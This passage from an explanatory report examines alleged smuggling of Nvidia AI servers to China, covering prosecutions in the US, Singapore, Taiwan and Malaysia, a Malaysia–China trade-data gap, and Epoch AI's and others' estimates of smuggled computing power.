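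Gerut also describes a March 2026 case against three men who allegedly planned to buy servers for China through fake customers in Thailand. When one drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, another told him to delete the references and added that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. Screenshots of the exchange are now in the court records. In October 2023 one of the men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, but an unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. A seller can check this kind of customer by asking to see its data center before shipping.

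The newest US case is much larger. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). According to the indictment, two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). A bank could have noticed this, because shipping companies normally charge to move servers rather than buy them. In one alleged deal, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, slightly fewer than the example site holds.

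### Cases in Asia

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, according to its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, which then went to Malaysia. Epoch AI's figures for the case add up to about 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million. A fraud charge lets prosecutors show that the buyer lied without having to prove where the chips ended up.

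Reporting on Megaspeed has since named one of the three defendants, Li Ming. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Outlook India's *Alice Huang’s Associate Li Ming Emerges In Alleged Nvidia Chip Diversion Network* (2026) alleges that Li is an associate of Megaspeed's Alice Huang.

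By July 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung had detained people at Albatron, a Taiwanese technology company, as part of Taiwan's investigation, according to Chen (2026) in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*. Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people over AI server exports, including the two Super Micro employees mentioned earlier.

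The public evidence is weaker for the suspected route through OBON, a company in Thailand. Senator Warren's June 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites press reports that US officials suspect Nvidia chips reached the Chinese company Alibaba through OBON. The letter also cites a Bloomberg report that a Chinese AI company had disclosed $92 million of servers with banned Nvidia chips to the authorities in Beijing, so buyers in China may leave better records than the smugglers who supply them.

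Malaysia's seizures are the clearest example of a physical check exposing smuggling. On October 15, 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment lacked the permit Malaysia has required since 2025. Officials believe the same syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts. One involved 72 servers, declared as "computer components", that officials seized in June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

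The officers did not need a list of serial numbers to see that something was wrong, because the boxes were supposed to contain electric components, not AI servers. Serial numbers could still help them now, because the companies that built the 102 servers can use them to look up who first bought each one, as Gigabyte did for the rack in Shanghai.

### What exposed each case

| Case | Declared as | Physical check | What exposed it | Amount | Status |
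|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | False paperwork and fake contracts | None reported | Unclear | 400 A100s sent; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Four people charged; still allegations in May 2026 |
| Texas, December 2025 | "Adapter modules" and "computer servers" | None reported | Unclear | $160 million, including attempts | Hsu pleaded guilty |
| Fake Thai buyers, March 2026 | Servers for use in Thailand | None reported | A company's compliance controls stopped the order | $170 million ordered, none delivered | Three arrested; in May, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges |
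| EarthMade, October 2026 | Servers for permitted users | None reported | Unclear | Over $300 million | Owner indicted |
| Singapore, 2025 | Servers for the buyers' own use | None reported | Anonymous tip | $390 million | Three charged with fraud |
| Taiwan, 2026 | Unclear | None reported | Unclear | Unclear | Detentions at Albatron; nine people charged over server exports |
| OBON, 2026 | Unclear | None reported | Unclear | Unclear | Suspicion reported by the press |
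| Malaysia, October 2026 | Electric components | Customs inspection | The same inspection | 30 servers, $12.2 million | Under investigation |

Bank payments and messages are evidence in at least three of these cases, but they may not have been the first lead, because investigators often get them with a warrant after something else has made them suspicious. A serial-number check could have started one of the five unclear cases, since prosecutors may keep the first lead secret to protect an informant.

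Physical checks had mixed results in the two large cases described earlier. Super Micro's auditors allegedly saw replicas, but Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because of resistance to an inspection.

In the Florida, EarthMade and Singapore cases, the buyers allegedly lied about who would use the chips. Nearly every chip on the shipment records would have been missing from the supposed users' sites, so an inspector could probably have detected the smuggling by looking for one or two chips picked at random from those records.

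But a visit helps only if the visitor checks the right thing. Epoch AI quotes an account of a broker named William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. The staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed, which they could have done without comparing any serial numbers with the export papers. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 H100s in its list of smuggled chips.

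### Only the cases that were caught

The table covers only discovered cases, so it cannot show which detection method works best. Suppose there are 100 diversions. Inspectors count the chips in five of them and catch four, while tips, customs searches and bank records expose 19 of the other 95. Counts would account for only 17 percent of the 23 known cases. Yet they caught 80 percent of the diversions where they were used, compared with 20 percent for the other methods.

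The known cases also differ from the unknown ones. People who discuss export controls in a group chat are probably easier to catch than people who don't. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments, so long-running schemes are more likely to come to light than one-off shipments. If replicas completely fooled the inspectors, the inspection would not appear in the table.

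The public also hears about these cases long after the smuggling. EarthMade's alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, two to three years before the arrest. A lawyer quoted by Gerut says most such investigations take years, so the methods smugglers use now may not appear in charges until 2028 or later.

Poor cooperation between governments hides other cases. In November 2026, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A day later, Malaysia's prime minister said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request to his government about the matter.

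### A $3.2 billion gap in trade statistics

Trade statistics can show signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compares the two countries' figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

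Smuggling would produce this pattern. According to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while a smuggler in Malaysia has good reason to declare them as something else. If the 30 servers seized in October had left Malaysia as electric components, the country's server export figures would not have included them.

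The sixfold difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because it could also have innocent explanations. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia builds an ordinary server and a dealer in Singapore sells it to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these add only a few percent and cannot explain the difference.

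Comparing the same figures for the years before October 2022, when the chip controls began, would be a useful test. If China's figure was already six times Malaysia's, smuggled AI chips are probably not the main cause. If the gap opened only afterward, the case for smuggling is much stronger.

The $3.2 billion gap is hard to convert into a number of chips because smuggled chips sell at a markup. At $34,000 each, the gap would represent about 94,000 chips. But in one deal on Epoch AI's list, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. If Chinese importers declared prices with a similar markup, the gap would represent fewer than 50,000 chips.

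Inspectors could find every listed chip at every data center in Malaysia and still miss servers that only passed through the airport, because no data center lists them. The trade figures can reveal the gap, but they do not identify the companies or serial numbers involved.

Malaysia could estimate how many chips should still be in the country by taking the number imported, according to customs records, and subtracting the number that left with permits. Inspectors could then compare that figure with the number of chips in the data centers. Teoh reports that the trade ministry has begun checking with customs whether anyone re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. The country does not require a license to import AI chips, so the ministry has to rely on how importers described them.

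Searching for individual shipments in trade records finds much less. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than half a percent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it would miss any that careful smugglers left out.

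### How many chips have reached China

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, puts the total computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China. The estimate does not include chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent remotely.

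Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging two estimates. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI assumes that about 25 percent of diverted computing power comes to light. This figure is mostly a guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud that suggest detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for chips, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. At 10 percent, the true total would be eight times as large as at 80 percent.

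The allegations are also uncertain, because almost 90 percent of the total comes from Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If Nvidia is right that it has located substantially all of them, the total falls to about 170,000.

The second estimate is based on the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of brokers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds chips that buyers smuggled in without a broker. The result is about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range than the first estimate.

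| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its black-market estimate partly on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical broker sells, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

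Random physical checks would avoid much of this guesswork, because they would include sites that nobody suspects. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If that is right, a random sample of 300 chips from complete shipment records, weighted by computing power, would include about nine smuggled ones. Finding nine would give a 90 percent range of roughly 1.6 to 5.2 percent, or about 350,000 to 1.15 million H100-equivalents, which is narrower than Epoch AI's range. However, inspectors would have to rule out innocent reasons for each missing chip, and nobody yet has shipment records complete enough to draw the sample.
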